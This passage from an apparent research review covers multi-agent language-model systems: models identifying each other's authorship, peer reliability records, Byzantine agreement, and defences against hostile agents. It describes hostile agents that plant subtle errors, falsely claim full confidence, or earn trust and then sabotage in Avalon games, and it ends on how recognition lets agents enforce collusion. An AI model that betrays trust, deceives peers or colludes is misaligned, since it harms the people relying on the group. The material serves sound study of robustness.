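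The newest models are much better at identifying authors, at least in prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the author without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol for only 59%. The clues included dry wit in Claude's texts, clichés in Gemini's, and differences in punctuation.

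Claude Fable 5.2 was much worse at identifying the exact model than the company, and got the model right for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It named the right company for only 35% of texts by models from eight other companies, and attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

So how anonymous a debate is depends on which agents take part. If they are all copies of one model and keep no notes between rounds, an agent can't tell which answer is its own, however well it recognises style. If there is one agent each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2 could probably match each answer to its company, and so find its own. Desai and colleagues didn't test debates, where answers may be shorter and more formulaic, and they didn't test whether models try to identify authors without being asked. But the judges in the medical study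 favoured their own models' answers even with the names hidden, so style can influence an agent that never works out who wrote an answer.

Removing the label from a message doesn't hide its author's ability either. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a Qwen2.5 7B agent faced peers that argued for wrong answers. The agent did steadily worse as the researchers replaced peers that were copies of it with the more capable Qwen2.5 14B.

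A designer can reduce differences in style by having one model rewrite every answer, or by standardising the text automatically. Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments from code and replaced variable names with neutral ones, without affecting whether the code worked. Ten of the twelve recognition results they retested then fell to chance level. A classifier trained to tell authors apart could still distinguish most pairs, so some traces of the author remained. Rewriting an argument is riskier than tidying code, because the rewriter may drop a detail that shows why the answer is right.

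The surest way to remove style is to pass on only the chosen option, such as "B". But this also removes the reasoning, which an agent needs to check the answer. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, reasoning accounted for about 69% of a peer's influence on Qwen3.5 9B. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, where simulated peers gave no reasons, six peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised the share of right answers that became wrong by 47 percentage points compared with a divided group. Six who agreed on the right answer raised the share of wrong answers that became right by only 19 points.

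## Does remembering each peer's record lead to better answers?

A record of a peer's past answers can show whether the peer is usually right, which a label that only separates an agent's own answer from a peer's can't. Suppose an agent asks yes-or-no questions of three advisers that make their mistakes independently. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker advisers sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. An agent that knows their records and always follows the best adviser is right 90% of the time.

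### How much weight each adviser deserves

An adviser that is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say "yes" when the true answer is yes as when it is no. This ratio is 9 for the best adviser and 1.5 for each of the others. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the agent can multiply the ratios of the advisers on each side and compare the products. When the best adviser says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 9 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, in favour of yes.

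Adding logarithms gives the same result as multiplying ratios, so the best possible vote gives each adviser the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The weights are 2.20 for the 90% adviser and 0.41 for each 60% adviser, so it would take six 60% advisers to outvote the best one. An adviser that is right half the time gets no weight.

Weighted voting can also beat the best adviser. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and four are each right 70% of the time, the agent should follow the best one unless all four others disagree with it. This makes the agent right 91.7% of the time, a small gain over the best adviser's 90%. A majority vote would be right 89.0% of the time.

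Agreement between independent advisers is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. If there are ten options and mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, two advisers who are each right 60% of the time and agree should outvote one who is right 90% of the time.

### How records can mislead

Real records are often short. If the agent has seen each of the first three advisers answer only five questions and follows whichever did best, it picks the 90% adviser about 77% of the time. Its accuracy is 83.2%, still better than a majority vote. After twenty questions, it picks that adviser 98% of the time and reaches 89.4% accuracy. A short record can also give an adviser infinite weight if all five of its answers were right. The beta formula from the section on reputation avoids this by estimating the adviser's accuracy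 at 6/7.

Tracking each adviser's accuracy also requires a way to check the answers. If nobody knows the truth and the agent treats the majority's answer as correct, the best adviser appears to be right 82% of the time and the other two 76%. That gap is 6 percentage points instead of the real 30, because the best adviser is marked wrong whenever the other two outvote it.

Individual accuracy records don't show which advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two weaker advisers should outvote the best one when they agree, and the vote is right 92.8% of the time. If the two weaker advisers are copies that always give the same answer, they always decide the vote, so it is right only 80% of the time. The agent needs a record of which advisers fail together to notice this.

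Finally, an overall record can hide differences in skill, as it did for the supplier that served large customers better than small ones. Suppose one adviser is right on 90% of engineering questions and 50% of legal ones, and another is the reverse. If both subjects are equally common, both advisers have an overall record of 70%. With separate records for each subject, the agent can follow the better adviser on each and be right 90% of the time.

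### Profiling peers before answering

Language models given a record of their peers' past answers don't necessarily use it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions after reading five earlier questions with two peers' answers, with one peer always right and the other always wrong. The researchers then swapped which peer was right, for the final question only. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, the swap changed the models' accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. The models had learned to judge the current answers and largely ignored the history.

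Zhou and colleagues propose a method that separates judging peers from answering the question. In the first step, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of its peers, ending with the name of the most trustworthy one. In the second, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer in the first step and 0 otherwise, and a reward for a correct answer in the second. Adding the naming reward to a single-step version reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

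The history doesn't show which answers were right, so the model has to work that out from its own knowledge. The history helps when the model can judge the answers to earlier questions but is unsure about the new question.

In the main tests, the model had four peers. In one version, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, all five models with reported results named the reliable peer at least 82% of the time. On GPQA, which has harder science questions, three large models did so 85% to 92.5% of the time. Two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

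Across eight models that saw their peers' answers but not the peers' reasoning, the profiles raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 percentage points on each test. In another version, the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly, and the average gain was 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.6 on GPQA. In that version, the two Gemini 3 models scored lower on GPQA with profiles than without, perhaps because the strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash and its answers added little to their own. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so a 5-point difference is two questions.

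The table shows GPQA results after the peers' records stopped predicting whether their answers were right. In the swapped test, the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record gives the right one. In the last two columns, all four peers are wrong.

| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Peers, profiles | Profiles, swapped | All wrong, no history | All wrong, profiles |
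|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained the most accuracy from its profiles and lost the most when they were misleading. It would have answered 90% of these questions correctly on its own. GPT-5-mini relied less on its peers, so it gained no accuracy in the normal test but lost much less in the others.

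Zhou and colleagues partly fixed this by giving the model its own independent reasoning on the question along with the peers' answers. When all peers were wrong, this raised accuracy from 35% to 55% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45% to 65% for DeepSeek V3.2. It didn't reduce accuracy in the normal test for any of the three models.

### A record for each peer and kind of question

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep the record outside the text that the model reads. Their system has three small peers, one strong in mathematics, one in answering questions from documents and one in programming. A central model turns each question into a direction φ, a list of numbers that is similar for similar questions. The record of each peer is a table of numbers M. After each question, the system updates it by the rule

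M(new) = γM + ηcφφᵀ,

where c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets how much one answer counts, and γ is slightly less than 1, so that old evidence fades.

To score a peer on a new question, the system calculates φᵀMφ, which adds up the peer's past successes and subtracts its failures, giving more weight to recent results and to those on similar questions. The weight depends on the square of the similarity, so a result on a question with similarity 0.2 counts 4% as much as an equally recent one with similarity 1. Another table records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, to address the problem of the two copies.

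The updates require someone to mark every peer's answer after each decision, including answers the system didn't use. In the experiments, the benchmarks supplied the marks. Accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues increased the share of marked questions from 5% to 100%.

They tested the system on 17,403 questions from six benchmarks in subjects it had not trained on, using five central models. The table gives a range where results differed between central models.

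| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use the best single peer | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| Use the peer with the best score for the question | 60.7% |
| Vote weighted by the scores | 60.9–61.0% |
| Central model chooses, without records | 56.0–60.0% |
| Central model chooses, with records | 59.9–61.3% |

Weighted voting therefore scored a little under two points higher than a majority vote and about 3.4 points higher than the best single peer. Nearly all of the gain over a majority vote came from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. One peer answered 28.7% of these problems correctly and the others 10.7% and 12.8%, so a majority vote reached only 22.8%. Weighted voting reached 27.5% with the smallest central model. As in the example of one good adviser and two weak ones, the agent would have done slightly better by always following the best peer. On MMLU,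 where the peers were closer in ability, weighted voting did about one point worse than a majority vote.

Another test mixed mathematics, document questions and programming. Σ-Mem's central models scored between 63.9% and 72.8% on it, while using a single overall score for each peer reached 51.4%. This gap somewhat overstates Σ-Mem's advantage, because the overall score halved the weight of its past evidence about every seven questions. Always using the best overall peer would have scored 55.7%, and the remaining gap suggests that separate records help when skills differ by subject.

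Feng and colleagues also changed which peer was reliable by swapping the usual best peer's right answers with another peer's wrong ones. When they swapped answers on 90% of the eligible questions, the records raised the smallest central model's accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1%. When they swapped answers on half, the two peers had about equally good records, and using the records made four of the five central models less accurate.

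### Better choices of peer without better answers

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record still helps if it only decides whose answer an agent reads. Six agents, all copies of one model, answered questions together. Each agent received one passage, but only two of the six passages contained evidence for the answer. The same two agents always received the evidence, and nobody told the agents which two.

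Each agent first answered from its own passage. Then, in each of three rounds, it read one other agent's latest answer and revised its own. A separate program chose which agent it read by scoring each candidate on predicted benefit, plus a bonus if the program had little data on that candidate, and picking the highest score. After each revision, the program compared the new answer with the correct one and updated its record for that pair of agents.

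The agents answered 40 questions to build up records, then answered 40 new ones. The researchers compared three starting points for the second set: the saved records, no records, and the saved records attached to the wrong agents. In all three, the program kept learning during the second set. The researchers ran the experiment twelve times with each of two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, varying which agents held the evidence.

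The records led agents to read another evidence holder's answer more often than when they started from nothing, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen and 4.1 points with Gemma. The quality of the final answers did not clearly change. On a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer, the difference was −1.26 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval −3.15 to +0.62) and +0.23 points for Gemma (−0.57 to +1.04).

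The study was probably too small to detect the expected gain. Among Qwen agents without saved records, reading an evidence holder's answer improved the reader's score by about 5 points more than reading another agent's. Redirecting 4.9% of the reads to evidence holders should therefore add about 0.24 points per round, or roughly 0.7 over three rounds if the gains add up. For Gemma, the same calculation gives about 0.4 points. With twelve runs, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 2.6 points for Qwen or 1.1 for Gemma. Detecting a gain of 0.7 points for Qwen would have taken around 140 runs. However, the confidence intervals are evidence against a gain of several points in this set-up.

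The saved records also had little time to help, because agents without them quickly learned which peers to choose. With Gemma, the records at first raised the share of choices that went to peers holding evidence by 9.6 points, but this advantage shrank to 2.2 points in the second half of the questions. Agents that started without records and learned whom to choose still scored higher than agents that chose at random, by about 3.2 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Gemma.

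Another obstacle was how little information readers saw. Answers were only about three or four words long, with no reasoning or evidence, and readers didn't see the other agent's record. In one case, an agent with the correct answer, "Mumbai", read a peer's "Unknown" and adopted it. With saved records, Qwen agents encountered an answer better than their own in 20.9% of reads, up from 18.7%, but they showed no sign of improving more per read.

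In a further experiment with a smaller model, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to different agents after the records had formed. The outdated records lowered the score by 1.5 points compared with having no records, but this result was exploratory. The main comparison tested whether records had a different effect when the evidence moved than when it stayed with the same agents, and it was inconclusive.

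### Can models act on a record they know?

Even an accurate record helps only if the agent relies on each peer to the right extent. Zhou and colleagues tested models with one peer that was always right. The small model Qwen 3-4B named that peer for 96.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Copying the peer it named would have given about 97% accuracy, but the model answered only 82.2% correctly. GPT-5-mini named the right peer 98.9% of the time and scored 87.8%.

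KAIROS, a benchmark from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), examines this problem with simulated quiz contests. It varies how much reason a model has to trust its peers, what the peers answer and how confident the model itself is. Models struggled both to resist peers' wrong answers and to use right ones to correct themselves. Song, Pala and colleagues report in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* that models lost more correct answers than they gained. Larger models became about 4% more robust when trained with peers present, but less robust when trained alone.

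How far to rely on a peer also depends on what a mistake would cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios with fixed rules, probabilities and costs, which make it possible to calculate the best decision at each of three stages. In one scenario, an agent can delegate a job to a partner or pay 3.5 for a backup that guarantees success. A failed job costs 12. If the partner succeeded at an earlier job of the same kind, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding again, so delegating costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, and the agent should delegate. If the partner failed the earlier job, its chance is 51%, so delegating costs 5.88 on average, and the agent should buy the backup. The partner's result on a different kind of job should make no difference. If the backup cost only 3, the agent should buy it even after a success.

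GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models ranged from 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.3%. So at least one model can use explicit evidence to rely on peers appropriately when the rules and costs are clear.

Weaker models often reacted to the evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In 36 pairs of histories, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision exactly when it should have, but both of its decisions were the best available in only 31 pairs. In one pair, it should have kept an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switched to a performance contract after the partner failed. Instead, it chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

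Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios, the best decision was not to test a partner before working with it, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. About half of all the unnecessary tests would have had no expected benefit even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Some models also missed chances to learn about partners through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, it was worth accepting a slightly higher cost on the first job to find out how good a partner was. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did this, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so once.

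To see whether the models were simply misjudging their partners, Chu and Huang gave them the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. Each model gained only one correct decision overall. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong that it had previously got right. A better estimate of a partner's reliability doesn't help much if the model then miscalculates how to act on it.

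### Why the results differ

The positive and null results are compatible because the studies used the records at different points. In Σ-Mem, software chooses the final answer by weighted vote, so a better estimate of each peer's reliability directly affects the outcome. Zhou and colleagues show the estimate to the agent that answers, which may ignore it. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the record affected only what an agent read, and the agent had to judge a few words without knowing how reliable their author was.

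This seems more important than how much the peers differed. The evidence holders in that experiment were far better informed than the rest. With Qwen, their first answers scored about 52 points, and the other agents' scored about 15. Without saved records, the average score of all six agents was only about 35 after three rounds. A program that used the records to find an evidence holder and passed on its first answer could have scored around 52. The records may therefore have been very useful for choosing whose answer to pass on, but not for choosing whose answer to read.

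A direct test would use the same peer records in three versions of one group. In the first, the records would determine whose answer each agent reads. The second would work the same way, but each agent would also see the records. In the third, the records would weight a final vote. The third version wouldn't need to show the agents who gave which answer, so it could use the records without adding to the identity bias found in debates.

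## Does tracking peers protect a group against hostile agents?

The records in the previous section were useful as long as reliable peers stayed reliable. A hostile agent may earn a good record so that its peers believe it when it lies. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things and coordinating with other hostile agents. Suppose each hostile agent has only one identity, so it can't invent others to outvote its peers (a Sybil attack).

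### Agreeing when some agents lie

The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. The same problem arises when a lead agent tells two helpers whether to accept a supplier's offer. Honest helpers have to make the same choice, and if the lead is honest, they have to follow its order.

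Suppose the lead tells helper 1 to accept, but helper 2 reports that the lead told it to reject. Either the lead gave conflicting orders or helper 2 is lying. If helper 2 is lying, helper 1 must follow the honest lead and accept. Helper 1 can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to accept in both. By the same reasoning, helper 2 has to reject whenever the lead tells it to reject. A lying lead can therefore make one honest helper accept and the other reject.

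A third helper solves the problem. Each helper passes on the order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one helper lies, each honest helper still has two true reports, one from the lead and one from the other honest helper. If the lead lies, all three helpers are honest, so they have the same three reports and make the same choice.

In general, a group of n agents can withstand t hostile members only if n is greater than 3t. If six agents could withstand two hostile ones, three agents could each simulate two of the six and so withstand one hostile agent, which is impossible. Larger groups also need more rounds of relaying, in which agents report what other agents told them. Under Lamport and colleagues' method, four agents with one hostile member need nine messages, and ten agents with three hostile members need 3,609.

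The method assumes that agents know who sent each message they receive. They must therefore be able to tell one another apart while they decide, but they don't need to remember how others behaved or recognise them afterwards.

Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit. Helper 2 can no longer invent an order, because it can't forge the lead's signature. If the lead signs both "accept" and "reject", the helpers exchange the two orders and apply a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as defaulting to "reject". Lamport and colleagues showed that a signed version works with any number of hostile agents. Two contradictory signed orders also prove to outsiders that the lead cheated, whereas an unsigned accusation might be a lie. Signatures therefore make a lasting record more trustworthy, although reaching agreement doesn't require such a record.

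Helpers can agree on a bad decision. If a hostile lead tells every helper to accept a terrible offer, they will all accept it.

### When several agents share a name

In *Byzantine agreement with homonyms*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues (2013) asked how many distinct identifiers a group needs. In their model, several agents may share an identifier, as when each agent shows only its company's internet domain. A receiver knows which identifier a message came from, but not which of the agents sharing that identifier sent it. Even a hostile agent can't change its identifier.

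Whether tracking peers protects a group against hostile agents depends on whether the network is synchronous, so that every message sent in a round arrives in that round, or partially synchronous, so that messages may go missing for an unknown but limited time. In either case, the total number of agents (n) must still be more than three times the number of hostile agents (t).

| Condition | Identifiers required | Ten agents, one hostile |
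|---|---|---|
| Synchronous messages | More than 3t | 4 |
| Partial synchrony | More than (n + 3t)/2 | 7 |
| Either, if a hostile agent can send each recipient only one message per round | More than t | 2 |

When messages arrive on time, agents that share a name can act as one agent by sharing information each round and agreeing on a common position. A hostile agent can disrupt its whole group, but not the others. With four names and one hostile agent, three groups remain reliable, so the problem is the same as with four individuals, one of whom is hostile.

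If messages can go missing, agents that share a name may fail to coordinate. If two honest agents with the same name then contradict each other, they look like one agent that is lying. To overcome this, at least 3t + 1 agents need a unique name. When ten agents have seven names, at most three names are shared, so at least four agents have a unique name, which is enough for t = 1. With six names, there might be only two agents with a unique name.

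As a result, adding an honest agent can make agreement impossible. With four names, one hostile agent and partial synchrony, four agents can agree but five can't, because the fifth has to share a name.

The value in the last row of the table is lower because a hostile agent can no longer imitate several honest agents that share its name. That row also assumes that recipients can count identical messages. A designer could enforce the limit in the software that delivers messages, which would have to tell all ten agents apart even though the agents would see only two names. Without names, deterministic agents can't reach agreement even if messages arrive on time and only one agent is hostile.

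### Small errors that add up

When a group repeats a task, a hostile agent can also spread its attack over many rounds. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) studied this in distributed training, where many computers, called workers, help train one model. In each round, every worker uses a small sample of data to calculate how the model should change, and a server combines these suggestions. The server may use the median instead of the average so that a few extreme suggestions can't do much damage.

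However, honest suggestions also vary, since they come from different samples. Suppose the honest suggestions for one of the model's numbers scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and hostile workers always suggest 0.5. A suggestion of 0.5 looks normal in any single round, but it pulls the median slightly upward every time.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this kind of attack works against any rule whose result wouldn't change if someone reshuffled the workers' names before each round. Such rules include the median and every other rule that ignores earlier rounds. In the worst case, some error remains however long training lasts, and it grows with the share of hostile workers and the noise in honest workers' suggestions.

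Their repair has each worker average its own suggestions over time. If gₜ is its new suggestion, it sends

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

where β determines how slowly old suggestions fade. If each honest worker averages 100 rounds, the standard deviation of what it sends falls from 1 to about 0.1. A constant 0.5 is now five standard deviations from the honest value. Hostile workers may ignore the formula, but a persistent push stands out whether or not they follow it. The server then limits how far any worker can pull the result away from that of the previous round.

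This method uses history without tracking peers. The server keeps no score for any worker, and each honest worker keeps a history of only its own suggestions. But the method works only if the same workers are hostile throughout. If an attacker could control different workers in every round, no method could remove the error. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, partly to stop hostile workers from posing as someone else.

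Other methods keep a list of suspected workers. Some exclude these workers permanently, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider very risky, and others clear the list at intervals.

In image-recognition experiments with 25 workers, usually five of them hostile, averaging over time generally improved all the combination rules tested. The proof for the server's limiting rule covers only groups in which at most a tenth of the workers are hostile, a smaller share than in most of these experiments.

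### Defences for language-model agents

Language-model agents can judge whether an answer makes sense, but the generals in the original Byzantine generals problem couldn't judge orders this way. Some defences rely on this ability, while others keep a record of each agent.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score, for instance 0.5 at the start. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates each agent's contribution to it. The system then updates each score by the rule

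new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating),

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.5 and the team gives a completely wrong answer. An agent that contributed 40% of it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while one that contributed 10% falls only to 0.475. On later questions, a coordinator sees the scores and gives more weight to agents with higher ones.

The main experiments used five small-model agents, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. Adding scores to the coordinator raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B agents from 65% to 75.5% on school mathematics and from 17.5% to 43% on a harder set of mathematics and statistics questions. In one of the other comparisons, with Mistral 7B on open-ended research questions, the scores reduced accuracy by 7 points. A majority vote also beat the coordinator with scores on school mathematics, apparently because the judge was often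 wrong about what each agent had contributed.

Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut the Qwen agents' accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if the system needs a strong judge, it might be better to have the judge do the task itself. Their hostile agents were also easy to persuade, and sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion.

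*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses agents' confidence in their current answers and keeps no record of peers. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, then the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The researchers measured confidence either by asking the agents or by training a classifier to estimate it from the model's internal calculations. In a test where six of the seven agents were "Byzantine" and every agent was connected to every other, the classifier version raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14% to 100%.

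This doesn't overturn the one-third limit, because the six agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could and didn't lie about their confidence. The researchers also used only ten questions per task, and chose ones that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. When agents stated their confidence, accuracy on the safety task rose only from 26% to 30%. The classifier did better, but it needs access to each model's internals, which a competitor is unlikely to allow.

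*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when hostile agents do lie about their confidence. In the paper's method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, and uses the rest to revise its answer. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects an agent to have. Agents ignore their peers' claims about their own reliability and carry no scores from one question to the next.

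In one test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition mathematics with three hostile agents, which sent wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. A majority of the honest agents ended up right on 93.3% of the problems under Self-Anchored Consensus, compared with 10% under the method of Zheng and colleagues. Self-Anchored Consensus limited the damage from communicating with hostile agents, but a simple vote among all seven before communicating would have scored 100%, because the four honest agents had all started with the right answer on every problem.

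Communication was more useful in a test with smaller models, where four stronger agents worked with two weaker ones and one hostile one. The stronger agents' accuracy rose from 68% to 71–72%, depending on which agents could talk to each other, and the weaker agents' accuracy rose from about 43% to 55–60%. Six rounds of communication among seven agents take 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

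Self-Anchored Consensus depends on agents judging answers well. An overconfident agent may discard the right answers and keep its own mistake. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, which they designed to defeat methods that trust stated confidence. A more careful attacker might write a wrong answer that is hard to fault.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) assign the judging to a separate group of evaluator agents. Their method combines the evaluators' scores and limits the effect of extreme values, as long as most evaluators are honest.

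Of these four methods, only credibility scoring clearly depends on peers keeping the same identity from one question to the next. Self-Anchored Consensus needs to label neighbours only during the current question, so that an agent can count one answer from each.

### Earning trust in order to betray it

A record of past conduct protects a group only if it predicts future conduct, and a hostile agent can make sure it doesn't. Under the beta formula, a supplier with 20 good deliveries scores 21/22, or 0.95. If it then cheats once, its score falls only to 21/23, or 0.91. It can cheat three times in total and still score 0.84, slightly more than an honest supplier with nine good deliveries out of ten.

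Credibility scores have the same weakness. With the η of 0.5 used above, an agent that reaches a score of 1 and then contributes 40% of a completely wrong answer still has a score of 0.8, which is higher than a newcomer's 0.5.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied trust among agents playing Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, two players secretly belong to the hostile side, and each knows the other is hostile. Players take turns proposing teams for missions, and everyone votes on each proposal. A hostile team member can secretly make the mission fail. The honest side needs three successful missions out of five, but it still loses if the hostile side then identifies Merlin, an honest player who knows who is hostile.

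All the agents ran on GPT-5.1. In the main experiment, five of them played 50 games under fixed names, with new random roles each time. At the end of each game, the agents learned everyone's role, and each wrote notes about the others to use in later games. Ellawela counted the favourable words in these notes after 20 games and compared the two best-regarded players with the two worst-regarded. Over the next 30 games, the best-regarded pair took part in 46% more approved missions than the worst-regarded pair, or 38% more not counting the times players had picked themselves.

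That compares two players with two others, so chance could explain much of the difference. It is also unclear how useful the favourable notes were. All five players ran on the same model, and the game redrew their roles each time, so a player's earlier roles couldn't show which side it was on now. Its habits might have revealed its side, but a good reputation alone was no reason to put it on a team. One agent noticed the problem in game 35 and warned that relying on past games "can be a trap".

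In other games, agents did different amounts of reasoning before acting. Hostile players let early missions succeed and then sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games (75%) with medium or high reasoning, compared with 27 of 76 (36%) with low reasoning. They did this in five of the six medium games and four of the six high ones, so the rate did not rise steadily with reasoning. More reasoning may well make such deception more common, but twelve games are too few to estimate by how much.

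This trust-building also took place within a single game, where players need names only until the game ends. It is therefore a reason for caution about trusting recent good conduct, whether or not agents recognise one another later.

Memory may have helped the honest side. In groups of five to ten players, the hostile side won 40 of 60 games when agents remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when they didn't. It won less often with memory at four of the six group sizes. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The agents also learned after every game who had been hostile, an advantage that real groups often lack. A saboteur in a market, for example, may never be found out.

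### Forgetting, limits and checks

One response to betrayal is to give older records less weight, so that an agent can't rely as much on its past good behavior. Suppose every past delivery loses 10% of its weight each time a new one arrives. A supplier with 20 good deliveries then scores 0.91, and one betrayal lowers its score to 0.82. This drop is about twice as large as under the ordinary formula, but an honest supplier that fails by accident suffers the same drop.

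Faster forgetting also helps agents that cheat a little at a time. With this rule, a record never carries more weight than ten recent deliveries, but it would take several hundred to tell a supplier that spoils one delivery in ten from one that spoils one in twenty. By contrast, Karimireddy and colleagues' repair works because it uses a long average, which exposes small errors that a short one would hide.

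Long histories cause problems when agents change their behaviour. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) deals with workers that switch between hostile and honest behaviour during training. A worker that has become honest may still be affected by its earlier misconduct, so the method looks back over far fewer rounds. The best length of memory therefore depends on whether the designer expects persistent attackers or changing ones, and an attacker who knows that length can plan around it.

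A market could instead let good deliveries fade quickly and bad ones slowly. This punishes betrayal for longer, but it is also harsh on ordinary mistakes. If good deliveries lose 10% of their weight each time and bad ones only 1%, a supplier that delivers correctly 95% of the time ends up with an average score of about 0.64.

Limits on stakes address the problem more directly. A supplier that expects nine more orders of normal size gains one point by cheating on the current order but then loses nine points, as in the earlier example of copies that share a name. Cheating on an order ten times the normal size would gain it ten points, so the market should cap orders at nine times the normal size or require a deposit for anything larger.

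This works only if buyers react strongly to a betrayal. If they keep trusting any supplier with a score above 0.9, the supplier from the earlier example can cheat once and lose nothing. The cap should also depend on what the supplier stands to lose. If the cap simply rises with each good delivery, a patient attacker will wait until it is high enough. An attacker that wants to cause harm, perhaps on behalf of a competitor, may not care about future business. A cap can't deter such an attacker, but it limits the damage.

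The remaining option is to check the content regardless of who sent it, as in Self-Anchored Consensus. A hostile agent then gains no extra influence by building up a good record. This would help against the failure in Zhou and colleagues' swapped-reliability tests, where models made mistakes by following a trusted peer. But checking works only where the agent can recognise a bad answer or a bad part. It can also miss small coordinated errors that look normal one at a time, which is where history is most useful.

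A purchaser that can't check every delivery can check some at random. Suppose a check always detects bad parts, unchecked cheating goes unnoticed, and a supplier that is caught loses the nine points described above. Cheating on a normal order then gains one point but has an expected loss of nine points times the probability of a check, so checking one delivery in nine removes the expected gain. The purchaser should include suppliers with excellent records in these checks, because otherwise a hostile supplier could escape inspection by first earning a good record.

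## Can recognition help agents collude or favour their own kind?

Cooperation among suppliers can harm the buyer. If all suppliers keep their prices high, each earns more than under competition, but each could earn still more by undercutting the rest. Collusion is cooperation in this social dilemma. Suppliers can sustain it the way honest traders sustain fair dealing, by making any supplier that breaks the arrangement lose more than it gained.

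Recognition lets agents limit that punishment to the one that broke the agreement. Five suppliers, A to E, might agree to keep one customer each and earn $10 per order, instead of the $4 they would earn under open competition. Supplier E then takes A's customer. If A knows that E did it, A can offer E's original customer the competitive price. E has to match the offer and loses $6 per order, while the other three suppliers lose nothing. If A doesn't know who took its customer, it has to make the same offer to all four remaining customers. The other suppliers then lose a total of $24 per round of orders, and the three that kept to the agreement have a reason to retaliate.

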